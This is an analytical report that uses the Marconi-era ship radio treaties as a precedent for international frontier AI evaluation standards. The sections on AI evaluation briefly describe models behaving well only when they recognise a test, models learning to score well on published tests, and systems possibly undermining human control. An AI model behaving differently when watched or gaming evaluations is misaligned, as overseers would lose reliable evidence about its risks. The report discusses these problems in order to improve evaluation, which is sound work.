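# Early radio regulation as a precedent for international AI evaluation standards

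## Ship radio around 1900 and the testing of frontier AI today

Wireless telegraphy sends Morse code by radio waves. It was the only commercial use of radio until broadcasting developed in the early 1920s, and its first real market was at sea. The Marconi Company of London dominated the trade in its early years, and its operators refused ordinary messages from ships that carried a rival's equipment. At several conferences between 1903 and 1927, governments required the company and its competitors to exchange messages and wrote common technical rules for ship radio. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, traces today's Radio Regulations to an annex of the treaty signed in Berlin in 1906.

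Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. Developers and governments put these models through AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The results serve as evidence about the model's risks. No treaty prescribes how to run such tests. A few companies lead the field and their home governments have a stake in their success. This is similar enough to the situation in radio in 1903 that the radio settlement is worth examining in detail. The parallels between radio and AI testing are this report's own analysis, except where a named work draws them.

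Early radio rules made machines work together, whereas AI safety tests measure danger. When two radio stations followed the same rule, a message got through and both operators knew it within seconds. Two laboratories that follow the same safety test each get a number, but they can't tell from the number alone whether it is right.

### How a spark set worked

Marconi (1902), in *The Progress of Electric Space Telegraphy*, explained his early apparatus at the Royal Institution in London. The transmitter had two metal spheres with a small gap between them. A wire ran from one sphere to the earth, and another ran from the second sphere up a mast to form the aerial. When the operator pressed the key, battery current flowed into an induction coil, a kind of transformer that turns a low voltage into a very high one, and the coil charged the spheres and the aerial. At a high enough voltage, the air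 in the gap began to conduct and a spark jumped across. The charge then surged up and down the aerial hundreds of thousands of times a second, producing a brief burst of radio waves. The sparks repeated for as long as the key stayed down, so a long press made a Morse dash and a short press a dot.

At the other end, a second aerial picked up a little of that energy and fed it to a coherer, a glass tube about four centimetres long with loose nickel and silver filings between two metal plugs. The filings normally blocked almost all current. An arriving wave made them cling together, which lowered their resistance to between 100 and 500 ohms and let current from a local battery trip a relay that worked a recording instrument. A small hammer then tapped the tube to shake the filings loose for the next burst. With tall aerials, the system covered about 100 miles.

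A wavelength is the distance from one crest of a wave to the next. Radio waves all travel at the speed of light, roughly 300 million metres a second, so a wave's frequency is that speed divided by its wavelength. *Wireless Telegraphy and the Mercantile Marine* (1913), from The Yearbook of Wireless Telegraphy and Telephony, describes the standard ship set of 1913 as transmitting on waves of 300 and 600 metres. A 600-metre wave oscillates 500,000 times a second. Any circuit has a frequency at which it oscillates most readily, which depends on the product of its capacitance C and its inductance L: f = 1/(2π√(LC)). Tuning a receiver to a transmitter means making this product the same in both.

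### Why neighbours drowned each other out

A tuned receiver builds up its response over many successive waves. Marconi borrowed a comparison from the physicist J. A. Fleming, who likened this to setting a pendulum swinging with puffs of air, which must be properly timed and keep coming. A plain vertical aerial radiated so well that it spent its energy in the first few oscillations, and engineers call a burst that dies away like this a damped wave. Such a short burst has hardly any definite frequency, so receivers tuned to quite different wavelengths respond to it. Two early stations within range of each other therefore could not work at the same time without mixing their messages.

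Marconi's remedy was to store the energy in a separate circuit with a capacitor, then release it through the aerial more slowly, as a longer train of waves. He compared the plain aerial to a heated empty teapot, which cools quickly, and an aerial with more stored energy to the same pot full of hot water. His best evidence came from Cornwall, where the big station at Poldhu could reach a tuned receiver on a ship more than 1,000 miles away without disturbing a station seven miles away at the Lizard, which used a different frequency.

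He was selling the equipment, yet even he conceded that a powerful transmitter nearby could stop reception. The US Navy was more pessimistic. In a letter of April 1902, printed in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963), its Bureau of Equipment warned that any sufficiently powerful station could block reception over a considerable radius but could not protect its own messages from a rival doing the same.

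Interference disrupted wireless reports to New York newspapers from an international yacht race in August 1903. Three companies (Marconi, De Forest and International) were sending bulletins from boats, and after the first leg on the Tuesday few messages reached shore whole. The New-York Tribune's *Rivals in Wireless War* (1903) reports that most of what arrived was stray letters and pieces of Longfellow's poem "The Wreck of the Hesperus", sent by a competitor. The vice-president of the American Marconi company said that its apparatus had cut out six of seven competing stations, but that the seventh, a high-power station on land, had sent "A B C" from nine in the morning until five in the evening. The reporter could not decide how much of the trouble was malice and how much was weather. If the company's own account is right, tuning blocked most competing stations but failed against a powerful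 one that was interfering deliberately.

Marconi told his London audience that the company had generally not fitted tuned apparatus to ships, because a ship in distress ought to be able to call any other ship within range. A tuned set would have been quieter and more private, but it would not have picked up a distress call from a ship tuned differently. The ships therefore in effect shared one common channel and its noise.

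### Why ships paid first

Wireless had to compete with the telegraph on land and with submarine cables across oceans, but ships had neither. *Inventing American Broadcasting* (Douglas, 1987) describes how Marconi saw the sea as an almost ready-made market, because ships plainly needed to communicate with shore and nobody else was yet supplying that service. Navies still signalled with flags and homing pigeons. News of the American naval victory in the Philippines in 1898 took a week to reach the United States by ship and cable.

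Radio suited ships partly because signals travelled farther over water than over land. Marconi (1909), in his Nobel lecture *Wireless telegraphic communication*, attributed the longer range to the conductivity of the sea's surface. In tests at Poole in 1902, he had found that a low spit of sand about a kilometre wide between the ship and the shore station noticeably weakened the signal.

Douglas shows that selling the equipment outright failed. A shipowner who bought a set also needed shore stations and trained operators, and nobody would invest that much in an unproven service. From 1899 the company instead offered a service, leasing each set with an operator, and it formed a marine subsidiary to run the business. The Royal Navy, the Italian navy and the Cunard line were among the first customers. For merchant owners, the benefits were largely mundane. The Yearbook of Wireless Telegraphy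 and Telephony, a trade annual with an interest in promoting the technology, lists cheaper insurance, berths and coal arranged in advance, and the ability to order a ship home at top speed when freight rates jumped.

The number of ships with radio grew slowly for a decade and then very fast. According to the same annual, 125 merchant ships had Marconi apparatus at the beginning of 1909, nearly 300 by the end of that year, and well over 1,500 in 1913. Governments therefore signed the first radio treaty, in 1906, when few ships had radio. They have no such head start with AI testing. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* that companies are already deploying AI at scale while basic questions about definitions and measurement remain open.

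### The companies, the governments and the dates

Guglielmo Marconi, born in Bologna, offered his invention to the Italian government, which rejected it. The Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, dates his first patent application in London to 1896 and the founding of his company to July 1897. Its main rival, Telefunken, began in Berlin in 1903 as a joint venture of the electrical firms Siemens & Halske and AEG. Telefunken was a national champion, a company that a government supports to compete with a leading foreign company.

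Germany called the first conferences. Its officials feared that Britain, which already dominated submarine cables, would gain a monopoly on wireless. Britain, home of the Marconi Company, and Italy were the company's chief defenders. The United States sided with Germany on the principle because its Navy also feared a monopoly, but Congress was slow to pass any law. France, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Spain also sent delegates. The treaty and statute dates below come from White's *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)*.

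| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1896 | Marconi applies for a wireless patent in London |
| 1897 | Marconi founds his company |
| 1899 | Wireless signals cross the English Channel |
| 1901 | A signal from Cornwall reaches Newfoundland |
| 1903 | Telefunken begins business; eight governments confer in Berlin in August |
| 1906 | A second Berlin conference adopts the first radio treaty on 3 November |
| 1908 | The Berlin treaty takes effect on 1 July |
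| 1910 | The United States requires radio on larger ocean steamers that use its ports |
| 1912 | The US Senate ratifies the Berlin treaty (3 April); the *Titanic* strikes ice (14 April); governments sign a new treaty in London (5 July); the United States begins to license stations under an act of 13 August |
| 1913 | The London treaty takes effect on 1 July |
| 1914 | A London conference agrees rules for safety at sea, including the use of radio |
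| 1927 | Governments create the CCIR, a standing committee on technical radio questions; the United States passes a new Radio Act |

### What an AI evaluation is

Korea and Singapore recently completed joint tests of whether AI agents leak data, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. An agent is a model that can act through tools such as email and files. In a simple hypothetical test of this type, the testers might build a mock company and give the agent a clerk's job in it. A supplier writes to ask about an unpaid invoice and, in passing, what the company pays a competing supplier. The agent has access to a folder that holds both answers. The testers run the scene several hundred times with different wording and read the replies. The score is the share of runs in which the agent disclosed the confidential figure.

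The score depends heavily on choices that the headline figure doesn't show. Suppose the agent leaks in 5% of single attempts, but a real snoop could try again. If each attempt independently has a chance p of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 64% when p = 0.05 and k = 20. One laboratory could therefore correctly publish 5% and another 64% for the same model.

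Tests of ability have a related problem, elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability so that a low score reflects the model and not the tester's method. A model that fails a hacking task with no tools and one try may pass it with better tools and fifty tries. Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. An agent that recognises that the mock company is fake may guard the company's secrets only in the test, whereas a spark transmitter worked the same way whether or not an inspector was aboard.

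These worries are widely shared. According to the essay *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, the work of more than a hundred experts, found that current techniques often fail to predict how a system performs in real use, partly because test environments differ from the real world.

### Who runs the tests

Developers test their models first because they have access before anyone else, and what they find can have large consequences. When Anthropic found that its model Mythos could detect severe vulnerabilities in every major web browser and operating system, it gave several organisations access to the unreleased model so that they could secure their systems.

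Governments began setting up their own testing bodies in 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute. In 2025 they renamed these the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The roadmap essay counts eleven jurisdictions with such bodies, including the EU, India and Singapore, and several belong to an international network for comparing methods. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and an executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework for government tests of frontier models. The other testers are independent evaluators, and one of the better known is METR, a non-profit research organisation in California. Both independent evaluators and governments working under voluntary arrangements depend on developers for early access to unreleased models.

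### What an international standard would settle

An international evaluation standard would have to specify what to test, how to test it, who may see the results and what consequences those results would have.

Agreeing on what to test is hard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares AI testing with clinical trials and civil aviation and finds both comparisons imperfect, because AI changes quickly and people disagree far more about what an evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. The question of how to test covers the choices in the mock-company example: the number of attempts, the tools, and the effort spent on elicitation. A standard for these choices could help quickly, since two institutes that agree on them in advance can at least compare their results.

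Decisions about who can see test results have to balance outside scrutiny against trade secrets and security. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system, for example, could help attackers. A result might bar a release, trigger extra safeguards or just be recorded. States differ most on these consequences, but they may not need to agree on them. The roadmap essay argues that common methods can serve both voluntary and mandatory regimes and would lower costs for companies that work across borders. If so, governments could agree on the measurement and leave the consequences to national law. That would be a real gain, though a much smaller one than the radio treaties achieved, since those treaties set binding rules for what stations had to do.

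### Borrowing from the past

Nuclear energy is the most familiar comparison. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI. Researchers have since drawn on more specific parts of nuclear regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on the powers of the US nuclear regulator, the reporting of accidents and near-misses, and liability rules that make operators pay for accidents and carry insurance. Electricity offers a more modest model. New York's fire insurers issued wiring rules in 1881, and American insurers later charged less for buildings that met such codes.

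Faveri and colleagues cover the telegraph and the internet, and their cases give mixed evidence on setting standards early. Twenty nations agreed on telegraph standards in 1865, before incompatible systems had become established, which is an argument for acting early. But the detailed rules the EU wrote for environmental data in 2007 assumed static datasets and fitted badly once live sensor networks arrived. Early agreement seems to help when the text is easy to revise and to cause considerable problems when it is not.

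Historians are warier. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues that history offers lessons but no blueprints. Röhrlich holds that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lay, and that negotiators had to draw it. This challenges the frequent claim that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI lacks one. The controls that survived were the ones states would accept, which were not always the most foolproof.

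As the table above shows, the first radio treaty had been in force for almost four years when the *Titanic* sank, and the US Senate had ratified it eleven days before the ship struck the ice. Digital Watch's *Why ITU’s legacy still shapes our digital world* therefore oversimplifies somewhat when it credits the sinking with swift international regulation of radio after years of stagnation. It also suggests that AI may have a "Titanic moment" of its own.

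It is safer to borrow a mechanism after identifying what made it work and checking whether the same conditions hold now. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) does this for nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asks of each whether it posed security or safety risks, whether it had both civilian and military uses, whether it was hard to enter the field, and whether there were physical assets to control. Nuclear technology meets all four conditions. Encryption meets only the first two, and US export limits on it did not stop determined users from getting strong encryption, while the weakened versions made for export left security holes that lasted for decades. Vermeer concludes that nuclear-style controls may suit AI if it turns out to be dangerous, expensive to build and tied to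 hardware that governments can monitor, but probably will not if it is dangerous and cheap.

Ship radio met the physical-asset condition because a transmitter was a bulky object in a named vessel that called at known ports. White records that the United States began enforcing its 1910 act with three inspectors, based in New York, San Francisco and Baltimore. A staff this small was workable because inspectors could examine the transmitters while ships were in harbour. Frontier AI only partly meets the condition. The data centres that train and run the models are large physical sites, but a model itself is a file that its owner can quickly copy or alter. An evaluator who has tested a model therefore needs some other assurance that the public is later using the same version.

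## The Marconi Company's refusal to exchange messages with rivals

By 1901 the Marconi Company's hold on ship radio depended on its contracts as well as its equipment. Shipowners could only rent a set, together with an operator who had orders to ignore ships carrying another company's equipment. The opposite policy, intercommunication, requires every station to exchange messages with any other, regardless of which company made their equipment.

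### Why the company rented out its sets

Shipowners' reluctance to invest was one reason for renting. *The early British radio industry* (Pocock, 1988) shows from the Post Office's files that British law was another. The Postmaster-General held a monopoly on telegraphs in Britain. In August 1898, after Marconi had reported a regatta near Dublin for a newspaper, the Post Office warned the company that any regular service of that kind would infringe the monopoly. The company asked for a licence that December and later proposed to charge about tenpence a word.

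The talks failed over money. The company wanted a free licence and offered the government the use of its patents for £30,000 a year in the United Kingdom or £50,000 a year in all British possessions. The Treasury thought the licence alone was enough payment for the patents. The Post Office broke off negotiations in October 1899.

The Post Office's own solicitor had already found a way round the monopoly, but the Post Office did not tell the Marconi Company's negotiators. A party did not breach the monopoly if it owned and operated both the transmitter and the receiver. The company's lawyers reached the same view (Pocock accepts that a friendly civil servant may have tipped them off). They thought the owner could even run the link for a client, as long as it did not charge for individual messages.

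Following this advice, the company built coastal stations and kept ownership of them. It put a set and one of its own employees aboard each customer's ship, and the shipowner paid rent for a fixed period, with no extra charge per message. In April 1900 the company set up a subsidiary, the Marconi International Marine Communication Company, to handle this trade. The parent company's first important merchant customer was a German firm, Norddeutscher Lloyd of Bremen, whose liner *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* sailed with a Marconi set on 28 February 1900.

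The solicitor's reading also gave the company a legal reason to refuse rivals, although Pocock does not make this point. If a British coastal station had taken ordinary messages from another firm's set, the two ends of the link would have had different owners and the exemption would presumably have lapsed. This reason could not justify a refusal in American waters, where the Post Office had no authority.

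### The contracts and the order to operators

Marconi operators, on ship or shore, exchanged messages only with other Marconi operators, except in an emergency. The company wrote this rule into its contracts, the most valuable of which was with Lloyd's of London, the marine insurance organisation, whose agents in the major seaports reported on the ships it insured. Douglas describes the agreement of September 1901, under which Lloyd's would install only Marconi apparatus for fourteen years and its stations would not exchange messages with other makers' sets. A shipowner who wanted to report to Lloyd's by radio therefore had to rent a set from Marconi. Colonel Hozier, the secretary of Lloyd's, was also a director of the Marconi Company.

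The Royal Navy was the company's main customer. In December 1899 the Admiralty had told the company that it would build its own sets, under a law that let the Crown use patented inventions. The Navy's torpedo school built some, but their range was about 50 kilometres at best, against 65 or more for Marconi's. In May 1900 the Admiralty ordered 32 Marconi sets at £196 14s 4d each, plus a royalty of £100 a year per set, for a total of about £6,300 at once and £3,200 a year. In that summer's manoeuvres, before the new sets arrived, one fleet's home-made sets failed completely because of poor insulation. The two sides signed the contract the following February. The company won the order largely on quality, and the order did not prevent the Navy's own workshop from later making 52 sets of an improved design.

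Britain and Italy later told other governments that their navies' contracts with Marconi prevented them from accepting a rule of intercommunication.

The refusal rule caused trouble with a customer almost at once. In August 1901 the *New York Herald* rented apparatus for Nantucket, an island off Massachusetts, and for the Nantucket lightship. Ships bound for America often made their first contact there. E. H. Moeran, the American Marconi company's lawyer, told the technicians not to communicate with ships that lacked Marconi apparatus and promised them a list of vessels. The *Herald* had taken the station to gather shipping news from every ship. It had trained the operators to send all the news they could get, and its lawyers denied that the contract forbade this.

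### The company's case

The company had paid for coastal stations on both sides of the Atlantic, and it did not make a profit until 1910. A shipowner who bought a rival's set and used those stations would contribute nothing to their upkeep, which economists call free-riding. Marconi also argued that his system's reputation would suffer if its stations had to work with inferior equipment.

The company complained with reason that rivals were infringing its patents. Adolf Slaby, the Berlin professor whose work the electrical firm AEG adopted, had experimented with apparatus similar to what he saw at Marconi's trials at Lavernock, in Wales. But enforcing patents through lawsuits was slow and expensive. In 1904 the company's manager, Cuthbert Hall, wrote that its position "depends far more on contracts than on patents".

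The experience of Reginald Fessenden, an inventor working in the United States, suggests that Hall was right. Kruse (2002) recounts in *From Free Privilege to Regulation* that Fessenden sued the De Forest company in 1903 over a receiver he had invented and won in 1905. The US Navy encouraged De Forest to keep supplying the receiver after the judgment. When Fessenden obtained further court orders, the company dissolved and its assets went to a new one, and Fessenden was never paid.

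Marconi's patents were open to challenge. The Admiralty contract stated that paying the royalty did not mean admitting the patents were valid. The physicist Oliver Lodge had patented a method of tuning in 1897, while Marconi was still developing his own.

Free-riding is a good argument for charging rivals' ships a fee but a weaker one for refusing their messages outright. The company had another motive for refusing. Douglas concludes from its internal papers that Marconi's ultimate aim was a monopoly. In 1903, governments began to discuss compensating the company.

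### A worked example

In an invented example, Marconi runs 70 of 100 equally useful coastal stations and its rivals run the other 30.

| Policy | Stations a Marconi ship can reach | Stations a rival's ship can reach | Marconi's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Intercommunication | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Every shipowner gains from intercommunication, but the smaller firm's customers gain more, because each side's customers can now reach all of the other side's stations. With 70 Marconi stations and 30 rival stations, Marconi's customers can reach 30 more stations and its rivals' customers 70 more.

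However, intercommunication eliminates the premium that the leader can charge for its larger network. If a shipowner will pay £1 a year for each station within reach, refusal lets Marconi charge up to £40 a year more than a rival for an equally good set. Refusal also tends to widen the gap between the networks over time, because a new customer will normally choose the larger one and help pay for its next station. Marconi therefore had good reason to oppose intercommunication, even though it would have improved service for its own customers.

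Free-riding complicates the example. If each coastal station costs £100 a year to run and Marconi spreads the £7,000 bill over 100 rented ships, each ship's share is £70. A rival that builds no stations can leave that £70 out of its price and still, under intercommunication, offer its customers all 100 stations. Marconi might respond by building fewer. Marconi's customers would still be better off than under refusal if the company kept more than 40 of its 70 stations, because 40 plus the rivals' 30 equals the 70 they could reach under refusal. Below 40, they would be worse off. The strength of the company's case therefore depends on how many stations would have gone unbuilt, which is an empirical question.

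The totals also don't show how much geography mattered. Kruse gives the usual range between ship and shore in the first decade as only 50 to 150 miles. If the only station in range belonged to Marconi, a ship using a rival's equipment had no shore station to exchange messages with.

### The *Deutschland* and the founding of Telefunken

In March 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the Kaiser's brother, sailed home from a much-publicised visit to the United States on the German liner *Deutschland*, which carried AEG's Slaby-Arco radio equipment. According to Howeth, the prince tried to send President Roosevelt a message of thanks, but Marconi's Nantucket station refused it because of the ship's equipment. Douglas writes that Marconi stations on both sides of the Atlantic ignored the ship, but calls this only the prevailing story. The liner's ordinary passengers had long had the same trouble, but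 it had attracted much less public attention.

Marconi blamed the technology, saying that his stations worked with suitably tuned apparatus and that he had no information about the waves the *Deutschland* sent out. His biographer, Raboy (2016), says the claim of technical impossibility was false, and there is good evidence for this. In October 1899, during the America's Cup races off New York, a ship with a set by the American maker W. J. Clarke exchanged messages with a Marconi-equipped ship for an hour, without difficulty according to Howeth. By Marconi's own account, the company's ship sets were also generally untuned. Moeran would hardly have needed to give the Nantucket operators a list of ships to ignore if their equipment could not have received those ships' signals.

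The German government sent notes to several other governments, including that of the United States, proposing a conference on international rules. In April 1902 the US Navy's Bureau of Equipment replied that it agreed a monopoly was dangerous and wanted all systems placed on the same level. The Kaiser met Marconi in Italy and told him that he objected to his company's policy but had no animosity toward him. The Kaiser also ordered German military and civilian stations to use only Slaby-Arco equipment. This policy was also exclusive, but it restricted what the stations could buy rather than whom they could talk to.

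Germany had two competing radio makers. AEG sold the Slaby-Arco system, while Siemens & Halske backed the physicist Ferdinand Braun's company. AEG and Siemens & Halske merged their radio businesses to form Telefunken in July 1903, a month before the first Berlin conference. According to Douglas, the merger was a way to present a united German front against Marconi, with full government support. The merger also had commercial advantages. Telefunken could use its parents' factories and sales staff, and its financier, Deutsche Bank, was an investor in Norddeutscher Lloyd, the shipping line that had given Marconi his first important merchant order.

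The merger made Telefunken a lasting competitor but did not put it ahead for long. By some estimates, based partly on German publicity, it outsold Marconi between 1903 and 1905. By 1912, according to Pocock, 953 Marconi sets and 478 Telefunken sets were working worldwide. Outside the British and German empires, where the two companies presumably competed on more equal terms, there were 322 Marconi sets and 114 Telefunken sets. The Berlin treaty's duty to exchange messages had by then been in force for four years and, by this measure at least, had not destroyed Marconi's lead.

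### Why the US Navy rejected Marconi's terms

The US Navy had been interested since 1899, when it asked to buy two sets. The company refused and said it would only equip twenty or more ships, for a royalty of £2,000 a year. Rear Admiral Royal Bradford, the head of the Bureau of Equipment, put the cost at $10,000 for the sets and another $10,000 every year. On 1 December 1899 he recommended adopting the system but warned that his budget would not cover it. Within days the *Herald* reported that he thought the price was too high and planned to buy the parts and assemble them.

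The price was not unusual for the company. At the exchange rate these figures imply, about five dollars to the pound, the Americans would have paid £100 a set and £100 a year. The Admiralty soon agreed to pay almost twice as much for each set and the same royalty. The sets may have differed, but price was probably not the whole problem.

A yearly royalty was a legal problem because American law barred the Navy from committing money beyond the current fiscal year. John Bottomley, who ran the American Marconi company, dismissed this as a "trite argument". The refusal rule added to the Navy's objections, because officers saw it as an attempt to give a British company control of international communications, as had already happened with the submarine cables. Douglas also found antisemitism in the officers' letters, some of which described Marconi, a Catholic, as part of a Jewish business conspiracy.

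The Navy and the Marconi Company tried again to reach a deal in 1902. The company offered to lend two sets for trials, but it would not sell them outright or quote a price for ten or more until the trials were over. The Navy bought eight sets from two German and two French makers instead. It also sent Lieutenant J. M. Hudgins to inspect European equipment. Howeth records that in August 1902 Hudgins ranked Marconi's first for merit and suitability, Braun's second and Slaby-Arco's third. In March 1903 the Navy nevertheless ordered twenty Slaby-Arco sets, which were cheap and easy for unskilled operators to adjust. The Marconi Company's terms also contributed to the decision.

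### What outside evaluators of AI can see

Raboy compares Marconi with today's technology companies, saying that Apple's products follow Marconi's approach to intercommunication and that Microsoft licenses Windows instead of selling it. The comparison fits frontier AI less well. A person who uses one developer's model can still communicate with people who use another's, and can easily use both models. No developer has an advantage like the 40 stations in the example.

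Developers have power over testing because they control the models and the information about them. They decide whether outsiders get early access to a model, and how much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice.

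Time limits matter because rare failures take many attempts to find. If an agent leaks a secret in one run out of 200, an evaluator with time for 100 runs has a 39% chance of seeing a leak. With 1,000 runs, the chance is over 99%. A short test could therefore miss a fault that would appear regularly among thousands of users.

The depth of access matters too. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator, argues for white-box access, which lets testers examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, because models may behave better when they recognise a test (evaluation awareness). Apollo would benefit from this access, but the problem affects any tester who sees only a model's answers.

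Developers can make an argument somewhat like Marconi's about free-riding, that outside access could expose trade secrets or weaken security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many details should stay confidential. It proposes that independent auditors review them privately and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as auditors do in other industries. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) addresses the practical side, drawing on three workshops and a set of interviews that together involved 39 experts, some from frontier developers.

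*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's pilot of a technical solution, which uses cryptographically secure environments to test proprietary models. These environments could in principle hide the evaluator's questions from the developer and the developer's model from the evaluator. If this works, developers will find it harder to argue that close outside testing must put their secrets at risk, much as the hour of messages in 1899 undermined Marconi's claim about incompatible equipment.

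### Why access alone is not evidence

Once a Marconi station agreed to take a rival ship's message, the ship had what it wanted, but an evaluator who gains access to a model still has to produce a sound result. By September 2026, several leading AI companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and that month Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make sure the results would be useful. In October, Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) similarly questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

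*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) treats a safety evaluation as a scientific experiment and suggests asking what it measured and which claims the measurement supports. The mock-company test from the previous section measured how often an agent gave away one figure in one invented scene over a set number of attempts. That result supports a claim about similar scenes, but it does not show that the agent keeps secrets in general, even if the evaluator had perfect access to the model.

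Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A good score on a published test may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on that test. These problems are more serious than short deadlines or restricted access, because better access alone would not solve them. A duty to admit evaluators, modelled on the radio rules, would need to specify how long they get and what they may see, and it would achieve little unless developers also made testable claims.

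### Several leaders instead of one

One company dominated radio in 1903, so its competitors and their governments shared an interest in intercommunication. AI has several leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of them can impose its own approach to testing on the industry by refusing to cooperate. If one opens its models to closer scrutiny, customers and governments can ask the others why they have not done the same.

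Companies have less commercial reason to push for access to AI models than they had to push for access to radio stations. Telefunken stood to win customers if Marconi's stations had to answer ships using its equipment. Those seeking access to AI models are mostly evaluators and government institutes, which have no competing models to sell. Rival developers gain little from forcing each other to admit evaluators, and they may all prefer to keep that access limited.

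Large customers could supply some of the missing pressure. For its trials in August 1904, the US Navy required American makers to guarantee that their sets could communicate with any other type of apparatus. Fessenden's company replied that it could not answer for the performance of competitors' equipment, such as an 1899 Slaby-Arco receiver, and offered to guarantee communication only with comparable sets. The Navy rejected this limit. A government that buys AI services could similarly make outside testing a condition of purchase, though the condition would need to be one that a developer can meet.

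## How the Berlin conferences of 1903 and 1906 outvoted the opposition

Forty-three delegates, eleven of them German, met at the Imperial Post Office in Berlin on 4 August 1903 at Germany's invitation. They represented eight powers but formed nine delegations, because Austria and Hungary sent one each. The meeting was preparatory and could recommend rules to governments but not bind them. The minutes, available in English in Neilson's *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy*, show how much control Germany had as host. It had drafted the list of propositions, and Sydow, its under-secretary for posts, both chaired the sittings and argued the German case.

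Sydow opened by attacking monopoly, citing the Marconi Company's exclusive agreement with Lloyd's. He argued that governments had to make the different systems work together and limit interference between them, or there would be "a contest of each against all".

### What held Britain and Italy back in 1903

Britain's delegate, J. C. Lamb of the Post Office, said his government had no power to impose such a duty. The Postmaster-General's monopoly ended at the limit of territorial waters. Parliament would have to pass a new law, and it would hesitate to harm a company that had built its service legally. Bordelongue, the chief French delegate, replied that laws could change, and that the longer governments waited, the more harm a rule would do to existing businesses.

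Italy had signed a contract with Marconi that February. Waterbury, one of the American delegates, gives its length as fourteen years in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (1903). Out of respect for the German invitation, the Italians had added a clause that let them ask for changes, but only with Marconi's consent.

Lieutenant Solari, an Italian delegate, proposed that governments temporarily adopt a single system, whichever was best. He denied having a fixed preference, though the only system he praised was Marconi's. His colleague Cardarelli then offered a compromise in which Italy would accept intercommunication if every system gave "a satisfactory guarantee for good mutual working". Bordelongue asked what good working meant and who would decide. Cardarelli suggested a range of 300 to 400 kilometres as the standard and an international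 commission as the judge.

The threshold of 300 kilometres (about 186 miles) would have excluded almost everyone. Waterbury put the practical range of ship sets at 30 to 40 miles and the makers' figures at 100 to 125 miles. On those figures, many of Marconi's own ship sets would have failed too. The French objected that a commission was an unnecessary complication, and the majority preferred to let buyers choose between systems.

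On 13 August 1903, seven delegations signed a protocol recommending that coastal stations exchange messages with ships regardless of the ships' radio equipment. Britain and Italy attached reservations instead. The United States signed. Its delegates had advised against any rule for messages between ships, because nobody could enforce one on the high seas, but they demanded such a rule in 1906.

### The delay, and the rules of the second conference

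Howeth's history of US Navy communications, the fullest narrative of what followed, records that Germany first planned the full conference for 1904. Britain and France asked for time to study the material. Germany then proposed April 1905, but by then Russia and Japan were at war. A third date, in June 1906, was postponed at Britain's request. One useful result of the delay was that in 1904 Parliament gave the Postmaster-General powers over wireless telegraphy, which removed the legal obstacle Lamb had described.

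The conference finally opened on 3 October 1906. Howeth counts 27 countries, but his list omits Montenegro, which had named Marconi as its delegate. The official minutes, *Documents de la Conférence radiotélégraphique internationale de Berlin* (Département des Postes de l'Empire d'Allemagne, 1906), show that Cuthbert Hall, the Marconi Company's manager, took Marconi's place. Montenegro's delegate therefore managed the company that the treaty was meant to restrain.

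Each country had one vote. An amendment needed the support of a second delegation before the conference would discuss it. It then needed a majority of the votes cast to pass, so a tie meant rejection. The German draft was the basis for discussion, and Sydow again presided. At his suggestion, the delegates agreed to keep their debates secret and to give the press only short notes on general progress.

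Britain wanted extra votes at later conferences for its self-governing colonies, up to a total of seven. The delegates rejected this by 18 votes to 7, with one abstention, but then accepted a German plan that let later conferences grant colonial votes, up to six for any one state. During this argument the Bulgarian delegate, Stoyanovitch, asked what practical meaning a majority decision could have if the minority was free to refuse it or leave. Bulgaria had itself lost a vote on money orders at the last postal congress, and had stayed in that agreement only because the congress granted it an exception.

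### Ship to shore

Article 3 of the German draft required coastal and ship stations to exchange messages regardless of which wireless system they used. According to the minutes, the British delegate Babington Smith provisionally accepted the principle on 4 October, the second day, provided that there were adequate rules against interference and that each government could exempt certain stations. The conference also agreed to his request to postpone the vote until it had discussed the operating rules. Howeth gives a more dramatic account, in which a British campaign to defeat the article collapsed under American and German pressure.

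The American delegation worried that amendments to other articles would weaken Article 3 in the meantime. On 8 October it declared that the article had to stand unchanged. The conference went straight back to the question of colonial votes and did not debate Article 3 until 25 October, although Howeth writes that the declaration caused an uproar and led to immediate debate on the article.

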